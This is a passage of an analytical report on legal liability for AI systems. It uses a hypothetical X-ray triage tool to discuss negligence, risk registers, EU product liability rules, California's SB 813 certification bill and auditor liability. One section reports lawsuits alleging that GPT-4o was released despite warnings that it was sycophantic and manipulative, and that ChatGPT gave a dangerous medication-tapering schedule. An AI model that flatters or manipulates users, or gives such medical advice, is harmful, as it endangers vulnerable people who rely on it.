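The patient could take most of these figures from the hospital's risk register. The register would also prove that the hospital knew about the harm and had worked out what it would cost to reduce it. If the developer had the same calculation in its register and never mentioned a second reader in its instructions, the patient could use that register against the developer as well.

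A register can also help the defence. Suppose the hospital knew only that between 10% and 50% of misses cause serious harm. A second reader would avoid a loss of between €360,000 and €1.8 million, and would be worth the cost only if more than one miss in six caused serious harm. If the hospital had recorded good reasons for expecting a figure near 10%, it could defend its decision not to use one even if the true figure turned out to be 25%, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have known at the time. Without the register, the hospital would also have to persuade the court that it had considered the question.

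The court doesn't have to accept the hospital's valuation. If the hospital had refused the reader because it valued each harm at €80,000, a judge who thought the right figure was €150,000 would conclude that it had undervalued the harm to its patients.

Even if the hospital was negligent, a patient has to show that the negligence caused the harm. Many courts ask whether the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The second reader prevents 60% of the harms, so on the averages alone each of the ten patients would pass this test, and the hospital could owe them €1.5 million in total. If the second reader prevented only 40%, none of the ten would pass, although the reader would have spared four of them.

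The threat of lawsuits also gives the hospital a financial reason to hire the reader only if it expects enough patients to sue and win. Four successful claims would cost the hospital as much as hiring the reader. If it expected three or fewer, it would save money by not hiring the reader. It may be right to expect so few, because a patient who waited too long may never learn that an AI tool was involved.

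The hospital might reply that no other hospital employs a second reader. Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios had missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. The tugs' owner pointed out that few tugs carried radios. Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, and English courts give particular weight to accepted medical practice if it has a logical basis.

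An AI developer is unlikely to get much protection from arguing that everyone else tests as little as it does. Even if developers usually tested triage tools on 20 urgent X-rays, a court could still find that a careful developer would have used more.

### How jurors react to the calculation

Under the Hand formula, comparing costs with harms should count in an organisation's favour, but jurors may punish it for doing so. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this on almost 500 jury-eligible Americans. Each read an account of a car accident. The accounts differed in whether the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand and, if so, how.

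Viscusi found that participants awarded punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, more often when the company had done an analysis. Even a sound comparison of costs and benefits did not make them less likely. When the company had followed government agencies' procedures and put a higher value on a life, participants awarded larger sums, apparently because they started from the company's own figure and went higher. A hospital that valued each serious harm at €150,000 could therefore face a larger award than one that used €80,000, even though the first hospital had taken its patients' injuries more seriously.

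Two real verdicts led Viscusi to the question. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed fire risks and the cost of design changes. Another jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million after a minivan's rear door opened and six-year-old Sergio Jimenez was thrown out and killed. Chrysler could have replaced the latch for a one-time cost of $100,000 plus 50 cents a vehicle. The judge later cut the General Motors award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court overturned the Chrysler award.

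Viscusi argued that liability should depend on whether a company made the right decision, and that analysing the decision should never count as reckless in itself. This seems right, but the Chrysler case is not a clear example. The family's lawyers accused the company of comparing the cost of a repair with the cost of concealing the defect and fighting the lawsuits, rather than with the harm to passengers. If the hospital wrote that only two of the ten patients would probably sue, at a total cost of €300,000, and that a €600,000 reader was therefore poor value, jurors would have good reason to be angry.

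In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun found Viscusi's result unsurprising after the outcry over the Ford Pinto. People had learned that Ford rejected an $11 safety change after comparing its costs and benefits. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz had argued in 1991 that Ford wrote the analysis for a regulator, not to decide on the Pinto's design, but the public remembered the more damning story. Even if a company writes a defensible document, it can't be sure how people will read it years later.

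The experiment is also limited because participants answered a survey, while real jurors hear both sides, deliberate together and may see a judge reduce their award. In further tests reported in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002), mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the award depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. They were also unwilling or unable to follow model instructions for setting an efficient award. Other scholars doubted that such work justified reform. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Richard Lempert criticised an earlier paper in which Reid Hastie and Viscusi argued that hindsight makes juries poor at setting punitive damages.

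*Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* compares a sample of state judges with Viscusi's mock jurors. The judges applied the rules of negligence better than the jurors, who misapplied them especially when an accident was unlikely but the loss would be large. Catastrophic AI risks fit that description, so an American developer has more reason than most developers to worry about a jury reading its risk estimates. In Europe, judges usually decide such cases and punitive damages are rare.

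### Reasons to write less down

If written analyses increase damages awards, lawyers may advise their clients to discuss risks by telephone. The hospital would still be negligent if it should have known about the missed cases, but the patient would find this harder to prove. The hospital would also manage the risk worse, because next year's managers wouldn't know what this year's managers had considered.

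The simplest remedy is to make records compulsory. If every developer must keep a risk file, keeping one is no sign of guilt, and a developer without one is breaking the rules. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will have this effect in Europe. In Illinois, the largest developers will normally have to send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. However, people may write compulsory records with a future judge in mind. A register can meet the rules by listing "missed urgent findings", without mentioning ten patients or the price of a second reader.

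Another remedy is privilege, a right to keep certain documents, normally legal advice, out of court. Cooley warns that the findings of Illinois audits may become evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of privilege before the audits begin. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that in much of Europe, advice from a company's own lawyers is often not privileged, so having them commission every risk assessment would work less well there.

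Broad privilege would encourage frank discussion, but it could hide the miss rate from the patients it affects. A better rule would protect opinions but leave facts open to disclosure. American law has done something similar for hospitals since 2005, letting them report safety problems to specialist organisations in confidence while the patient's medical record remains available.

The law can also protect people who fix a problem. American courts generally don't let claimants use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence. Under the EU directive, an update doesn't by itself show that the previous version was defective. Without such rules, the X-ray developer might hesitate to release an update that missed fewer cases.

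### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU gives injured people a right to evidence and makes it risky for a company to withhold it. Its new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 law continues to apply to earlier products.

The directive settles that software is a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and a hospital that builds a tool for its own use can too. A hospital that buys a tool and substantially changes it without the developer's involvement, for example by retraining it on children's X-rays, could also become liable as a manufacturer.

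Only individuals, not companies, can claim. They can recover losses from death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data they don't use for work. Discrimination and invasions of privacy don't qualify by themselves, although the AI Act also aims to prevent them.

A patient who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the preamble, the developer may have to compile a new document from the information it has. The court could therefore order a table of misses at each hospital, even if the developer had kept only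 separate complaints. But the developer cannot compile a risk assessment that it never did, so the duty to disclose works best alongside a duty to keep records.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. In five situations, however, the court must presume part of this:

| What the court finds | What it presumes | How this might happen with the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
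| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It refuses to hand over the results of its tests |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm | Defect | It has no means of keeping a log that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect | It ranks every X-ray as ordinary for a whole night |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | It overlooks faint shadows, and a patient with a faint shadow waited too long |
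| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Experts can't explain why the neural network missed the finding |

These presumptions could decide a case. Suppose people are entitled to expect a miss rate of 2%, but the tool misses 3%, so 15 patients a year are seriously harmed instead of ten. The developer could argue that there was only a one-in-three chance that a sound tool would have caught any one patient's case. If each patient had to prove from those averages that the defect caused their harm, all 15 might lose. If the court presumes causation, the developer has to disprove it, though it could try to do so with the same averages.

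The developer can rebut any of the presumptions with the right kind of evidence. A test in which the tool missed one of 236 urgent cases could help rebut a presumed defect, but a well-kept risk file would not.

Poor risk management could still hurt the developer in a product liability case. If a court treated the AI Act's duty to manage risks as a safety requirement of the kind in the table, it could presume a good tool defective because the developer had neglected the risk file. The duty doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and courts will have to decide whether breaking a rule about process is enough to presume a defect.

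### What the developer can argue in its defence

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If version 4 of the tool started missing more cases, the developer would be responsible even if version 3 had been safe when the hospital bought it.

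The developer can also raise the development risk defence, arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced objective knowledge available, not what the developer knew. A developer that never looked for a hazard cannot rely on its ignorance, so it has less reason to leave risks unrecorded. If its files showed that an engineer had found the defect, the defence would almost certainly fail.

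Another defence applies only if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, so showing that the tool met every rule wouldn't be enough.

Neither the hospital's fault nor a contract can limit the developer's liability to the patient. If the tool was defective and the hospital should have hired a second reader, the patient can still recover the full €150,000 from the developer. The developer can then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

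### Different rules in different countries

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. By mid-August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts and seven at an early stage. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

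The national laws also differ in ways that affect risk records. The lawyers Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Denmark's draft lets courts order companies to create new documents from existing information. Finland's draft lets courts decide only how companies present the evidence they already have, and rules out fines for refusing. Finland also omits the development risk defence, which Germany and at least eight other countries are keeping. The X-ray developer might therefore be liable for an undiscoverable defect in Finland but not in Germany.

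The directive doesn't cover negligence claims against the hospital. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A patient who sues the hospital for not hiring a second reader therefore depends on national rules to see the hospital's risk register, though the same patient could use the EU's disclosure rules against the developer.

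### Lawsuits over internal warnings

In the United States, people who say AI harmed them have begun to base lawsuits on what developers knew. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to an Associated Press report relayed by the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, the central allegation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too eager to please and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

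These are allegations, but they show why a plaintiff would want the internal records. If the warnings existed and were specific, they would be strong evidence that the company could foresee the harm. Applying the Hand formula would also require estimates of how much harm a delay would have prevented and how much the delay would have cost OpenAI. A warning that the model was too agreeable, with no estimate of how often this would hurt someone, would prove much less than the hospital's register does.

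On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Three suits announced by Tech Justice Law (2026) accuse the company of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

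Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a case close to the hospital example. The parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing because ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. If the conversation survives, they may not need OpenAI's files to show what ChatGPT told her. To prove negligence, they would also need evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen such advice and could reasonably have prevented it, and the company's internal risk assessments are an obvious place to look.

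## Whether a certificate or a recognised framework protects a developer

Although a developer's internal records can be used against it in court, a certificate might help its defence. Suppose a patient sues the X-ray developer over a missed urgent case, and the developer shows that an outside body had certified its tool. Depending on the law, the certificate could make no difference, defeat the claim, or help the developer without deciding the case.

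### Five possible effects

| Legal effect | What happens to the patient's claim |
|---|---|
| None | The court ignores the certificate |
| Relevant evidence | The court weighs the certificate along with everything else |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the patient produces evidence that it didn't |
| Affirmative defence | The developer wins if it proves certain facts, even if the patient proves negligence |
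| Full bar | The court dismisses the claim without deciding whether the developer was careless |

American and English courts usually treat compliance with a recognised standard as relevant evidence. The developer can cite its compliance, and the person suing can argue that the standard was too low.

The names of the stronger effects can mislead readers about how much protection they give. In a negligence case, the patient already has to prove that the developer was careless, so a presumption that any contrary evidence can rebut adds little. How hard an affirmative defence is to establish depends on what the developer has to prove. If holding a certificate is enough, the defence is almost a full bar to the claim.

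The EU's presumption of conformity isn't on this scale, because it doesn't decide patients' claims.

### Two Medtronic cases

American medical device law shows how the depth of a review can decide its legal effect. A 1976 statute stops states from setting device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A court that finds a design negligent may be setting such a requirement, so manufacturers have argued that the statute bars patients' claims.

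In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr's claims go ahead after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery, even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device. The FDA had cleared it because it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but if the older device was dangerous, the new one may be too. The Court noted that equivalence reviews took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 hours for the FDA's full premarket approval.

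The catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure, had received that full approval. To get approval, the manufacturer had to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device was safe and effective, and it then needed permission for any change that affected safety. The Court ruled eight to one that the statute barred the Riegels' main claims, including negligence. Patients can still sue under state law if a manufacturer breaks the FDA's requirements.

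Full approval fixed detailed requirements for that particular catheter, and a jury that called the design unsafe would have contradicted them. The hours of review mattered indirectly, because a regulator can fix such requirements only after examining the design closely. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, doubted that Congress had meant to take away patients' right to sue. She suggested that a manufacturer might instead use the approval as a defence, which is the next weaker form of protection.

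The FDA usually clears software that ranks scans for radiologists on the basis that it is equivalent to a device already on the market, so clearance probably wouldn't stop a patient from suing the developer of X-ray software. Full approval is rare. In 2005 the FDA granted it to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 on the basis of equivalence.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be an even weaker reason to bar a claim, because the auditor may never look at the tool. Even a long review of a frontier model can be narrow. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours of work, about as many as an average premarket approval, but examined only how fast AI research was speeding up.

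### California's certification shield

California considered several of these effects for one bill, Senate Bill (SB) 813. In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced his bill's unrelated text with an AI certification plan. The state's Attorney General would designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI.

If a system was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have an affirmative defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and advised companies to include it in their legal defence and insurance plans.

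The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), described the bill's protection as "near total immunity". It would have covered companies that used a certified system as well as the developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer for negligence.

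According to the same analysis, certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. The Attorney General could reject an applicant but could not change its plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, could qualify.

The certifiers would have checked whether developers exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices, but each would have written its own requirements. One might have required the X-ray tool to catch all 149 urgent cases in a test, while another might have accepted a written testing policy. A patient's negligence claim would have failed whichever certificate the developer held.

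Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who bring such claims, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good standard, and that injured people shouldn't lose their claims because the certifier's standard was poor. Three civil society groups asked McNerney to remove the shield. Industry groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The trade association TechNet wanted California to use existing standards bodies such as ISO, and the California Chamber of Commerce found terms like "heightened care" too vague.

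McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, and to give it only to developers. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption offered developers much less protection than the defence, since claimants already had to prove negligence. In May 2025, the committee held the bill back.

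By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission that would designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), but lists no protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions. TechNet now complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives", which was fair, because protection from lawsuits had been the main incentive.

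### From testing systems to auditing controls

In June 2026 McNerney rewrote the bill around two levels of standards for AI systems. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a minimum standard would have covered whether a system met state safety and reliability requirements, and an advanced standard whether it substantially exceeded them and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". A seven-member commission would have written both. For example, it could have set a maximum miss rate for chest X-ray triage tools, and an independent verification organisation (IVO) could then have tested a tool against that limit.

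Under the committee's July amendments, if someone sued over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the published standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The analysis attributes this change to feedback from unnamed stakeholders. It attributes another to Encode, an advocacy group. That change let the legislature appoint two of the commission's members so that the governor wouldn't choose nearly all of them.

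The Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members couldn't know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Assembly's appropriations analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), estimated that the cost would probably be tens of millions of dollars. California's technology department feared that the commission's recommendations would conflict with its own work under SB 53, the state's existing frontier AI law.

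In late August lawmakers removed the commission and both levels of standards, and the state's Government Operations Agency would choose the IVOs instead. The objections probably contributed to these changes, although the legislature's analyses don't give a reason.

The version of 24 August still defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements. Two days later lawmakers changed this to a check on the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. They had also removed the words "on the system or model" from the clause about lawsuits, so it no longer required an audit of the system itself. The published analyses don't identify who asked for the new definition.

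Anthropic supported the final bill. It said audits would examine a company's controls, while IVOs would have the expertise to test advanced models.

The bill then passed easily, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records no vote against it in the Senate's final roll call. The governor signed it on 9 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs.

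| Version of SB 813 | What the reviewer would examine | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The developer's care, under the certifier's own requirements | Affirmative defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same, for a particular model or application | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Much the same | None specified |
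| June 2026 | Whether the system meets or substantially exceeds minimum standards | None specified |
| July 2026 | The system and the developer's internal controls | Relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted law, September 2026 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Relevant but not conclusive |

None of these versions combined strong protection for developers with a fixed public standard for AI systems. The protection would have been strongest when certifiers could write their own requirements, and it was gone by the time lawmakers proposed standards for systems.

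The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or be audited, and it doesn't make anyone liable solely for failing to meet a standard. An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

In a negligence case, the X-ray developer could use an audit of its controls as evidence of care. The audit might show that two managers had to approve each release, but it would be weak evidence about the miss rate. An IVO could also measure the miss rate, but it isn't clear whether that test would count as an "audit" under the clause about lawsuits. Even if it didn't, the developer could present the result under the ordinary rules of evidence.

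The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that the clause gives weight to "identified standards" without defining them, and might turn a voluntary audit into something courts expect. This concern is reasonable, because a patient's lawyer could ask why the X-ray developer had skipped an audit that its competitors paid for, even though the law rules out liability based on that alone. Such pressure may also be one of the few remaining reasons for a developer to volunteer for an audit.

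### Texas and Colorado reward risk management

Texas and Colorado chose to reward a company's own risk management instead of an outside certificate. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through user feedback or adversarial testing, even if it follows no framework.

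Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Texas law, with penalties of up to $200,000 per violation. The defence therefore protects companies only from claims by the state. A patient could still sue the X-ray developer under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

The Texas defence may not be used often. Many of the bans apply only to intentional conduct, and a company will rarely learn from testing a model that it intended a violation, though head office might learn that an employee did.

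Colorado's 2024 AI act addressed discrimination in important decisions such as hiring, lending and health care. A company would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if it met the act's specific duties, which for many companies using AI included a risk management programme and impact assessments. The act would also have given an affirmative defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework.

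Nobody used the defence in Colorado's AI act, because the act never took effect. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and human review instead of risk management programmes.

Both defences require a company to find the problem itself, which is good because it gives the company a reason to look. Tying the defences to a framework is less useful, because NIST leaves the risk limit to the organisation, so a court has little to measure "substantially complies" against.

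### What a safe harbour buys

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a party from liability, wholly or partly, if it met a stated condition. Supporters argue that voluntary certification needs a reward like this because an audit costs money, takes engineers' time and may uncover something embarrassing, so a developer might otherwise skip it. Fathom now expects the market to provide the reward, because buyers may prefer verified products. But buyers have to know which certificates to trust, and TRUSTe's privacy seal sold well even though it attracted untrustworthy websites.

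Legal protection could make that problem worse. Suppose one developer's tool misses 0.5% of urgent cases and another's misses 5%. At the hospital, the better tool seriously harms two or three patients a year and the worse one harms 25. If every harmed patient won €150,000, the better developer would pay an average of €375,000 a year and the worse one €3.75 million. A certificate that halved these payments would save the better developer about €190,000 and the worse one nearly €1.9 million. If the certificate cost €300,000, only the worse developer would buy it.

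A certifier would let this happen if it only checked for a sensible testing policy. Testing the tools themselves would prevent it, because the worse tool would almost certainly fail, however much its developer wanted the protection.

Supporters also say that a safe harbour makes the law clearer. Under negligence law, a developer often learns only after an accident that it should have tested more, whereas with a certificate it could know in advance how much testing is enough. This argument is persuasive if the certificate is based on a published test, but less so if it is based on a standard like "heightened care", which leaves the developer uncertain about what the certifier will require instead of what a court will. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cautioned lawmakers against creating expectations too early about which rules should exist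 and who should certify good faith.

A safe harbour in one state also gives developers only limited clarity. TechNet pointed to a similar IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that developers might face conflicting ideas of best practice. A certificate that helped the X-ray developer in one state could give it no protection in another.

Lawmakers can require participation instead of offering legal protection in exchange for it, as Illinois does with audits of frontier developers. The argument for a safe harbour is therefore strongest where a mandate is politically impossible or nobody knows enough to write one. In the second case, however, nobody would know what a developer should have to do to qualify for protection either.

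### Who pays for the protection

A safe harbour can leave the people harmed to bear their own losses. If the X-ray tool only just met its 2% requirement and a safe harbour barred all claims against its developer, the ten seriously harmed patients would bear losses of €1.5 million a year, unless they had insurance or could recover from the hospital.

Even partial protection can also weaken the developer's reason to improve the tool. Suppose a certified tool misses 3% of urgent cases, and cutting that to 2% would cost €400,000 a year and spare five patients a year from serious harm. If all five sued and won, their claims would cost the developer €750,000, so it would save money by fixing the tool. If the certificate halved their chance of winning, the expected cost would fall to €375,000, and the developer would save €25,000 by leaving the tool as it was.

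The California Senate Judiciary Committee also expected that the first version of SB 813 would give developers little economic reason to keep looking for new risks once they had immunity. It thought companies using certified systems might avoid investigating problems, because knowing about them could make the companies' conduct look intentional. In the committee's view, the bill would have limited how much care developers took, because they had to do only enough to keep their certificates.

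Using a demanding test partly addresses this criticism. A tool that missed 3% of urgent cases would pass the 149-case test only about 1% of the time, so few such tools would get protection. But the test would not cover other hazards, such as an overnight outage, and a full bar on claims would protect the developer from liability for those too.

A levy on triage tools could instead fund compensation for harmed patients. The United States has had a similar scheme for common childhood vaccines since the late 1980s. A tax on each dose finances a fund for people the vaccines injure, and manufacturers are largely protected from lawsuits over vaccine design. A levy would remove much of the unfairness, but it wouldn't give developers a reason to improve their tools unless those with worse tools paid more.

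A narrower rule would limit the protection to what the certifier verified. If an independent tester found that version 3 of the tool missed at most 2% of adults' urgent cases, a court could presume that version 3 met that requirement and make the patient produce evidence against it. The presumption wouldn't cover outages, children's X-rays or version 4. A certificate for the developer's management system could still serve as evidence that the company was well organised, but it would create no presumption about the tool.

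## When auditors, certifiers and insurers bear the loss

A patient harmed because an AI tool missed a problem on an X-ray may find that the developer is bankrupt or legally protected from the claim. The obvious party to sue next is whoever audited or certified the tool. The patient's chances depend largely on what the auditor or certifier vouched for and whom it expected to rely on that assurance.

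Suppose a consultant privately advises the developer to test on more X-rays and keep a better risk register. The developer can ignore the advice, and the hospital never hears about it. If the advice is bad, the consultant has usually failed only the client. But if the consultant publishes a statement that version 3 misses at most 2% of urgent cases, that statement is meant for other people to act on, so courts have a reason to ask whether the consultant owed them a duty of care too.

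### Lenders, beans and slippery shoes

Writing for New York's highest court in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) set the best-known limit on this duty. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified a balance sheet that put a rubber importer's net worth at just over $1 million, when the importer was insolvent. One of the importer's employees had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger, and the auditors apparently never looked at the 17 fake invoices behind the entry. Touche had supplied 32 signed copies of the balance sheet without knowing who would see them. The importer showed one to a finance company, which lent the importer money and lost much of it.

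A jury awarded the lender $187,576. Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit careless but threw out the award, because accountants would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the case with an earlier one in which public weighers had misstated the weight of some beans. The weighers owed the buyer care because they had given the buyer their certificate, knowing it would determine how much the buyer paid.

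Accountants remain liable to outsiders for fraud, which in Cardozo's view includes claiming knowledge they don't have. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books. A jury could call that fraud if its staff never checked, and the court ordered a new trial on this point. An AI auditor would take the same risk by certifying that none of the test X-rays came from the training data without opening the training records.

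American law has since become somewhat more generous. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of court decisions, a professional who carelessly gives false information can owe compensation for financial losses to a limited group of people. These are the people the professional means to guide, or knows the client means to guide. If the developer tells the tester that the report is for this hospital, the hospital probably belongs to that group, but a hospital that finds the report online a year later may not. In a later Massachusetts decision, reproduced in Harvard University's *B. Economic Harm*, the court still refused to protect every reasonably foreseeable reader of an audit report.

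These limits apply to financial loss, and courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. Section 324A of the Restatement covers services that the provider should recognise as necessary for someone else's protection. A careless provider can be liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the danger, the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed the injured person, or the client or the injured person relied on the work. Even private work can therefore create a duty to strangers. If the hospital paid a firm to watch for outages and the firm failed to, a patient could argue that the firm had taken over part of the hospital's duty.

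A seal of approval can have the same effect. In 1966 a Californian named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was severely injured. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, whose publisher, Hearst, told readers it satisfied itself that products advertised in the magazine were good ones. She alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. Ault (1969), writing for a state appeal court in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp*, held that she could sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst had lent its reputation to help sell the shoes, and its seal implied that it had taken reasonable steps to examine them independently.

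The court decided only that Hanberry had a valid claim, not that Hearst had been careless. It also refused to make Hearst liable without fault, since a firm that examines samples can't be responsible for one pair of shoes with a manufacturing defect. By the same reasoning, a tester shouldn't be liable just because a bad tool passed a properly run test by luck.

Carrying an advertisement isn't enough to create liability. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal distinguished *Hanberry* and rejected a claim against a magazine that had run an advertisement without endorsing the product.

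### Breast implants and the missing gel

In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone unapproved for use in the body. The implants were prone to rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* reports that about 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected. PIP went into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times.

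TÜV had also examined the design documents, but it never tested the implants. It announced its audits in advance, and before each one PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid evidence of the unapproved one.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body has to do. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) found no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The judges added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and left it to national law to decide when patients can sue them.

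Schmitt lost in Germany because the lower court had found no breach of duty. Three years later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had to decide whether such a claim was possible at all, when a health insurer sued TÜV for the €50,287 it had spent on operations on 26 women. The court rejected the argument that TÜV's contract with PIP also protected patients (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020). It reasoned that PIP had bought the certification to get access to the market, that patients never saw TÜV's work, and that the CE mark is a legal condition for sale rather than a special seal of quality.

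The judges nevertheless held that a notified body can be liable to patients in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. They pointed out that if only the manufacturer could sue, a certifier could be sued for being too strict but not for being too lax. This seems the best argument for letting outsiders sue, and it fits the evidence from Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, who greatly underreported pollution.

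The ruling sent the insurer's case back to a lower court, and the principle has not helped German patients so far. TÜV Rheinland announced in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that a court had dismissed the last German claim, in line with more than 240 earlier decisions, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. The announcement cites the Federal Court's 2017 decision against Schmitt but not its 2020 ruling that notified bodies can be liable.

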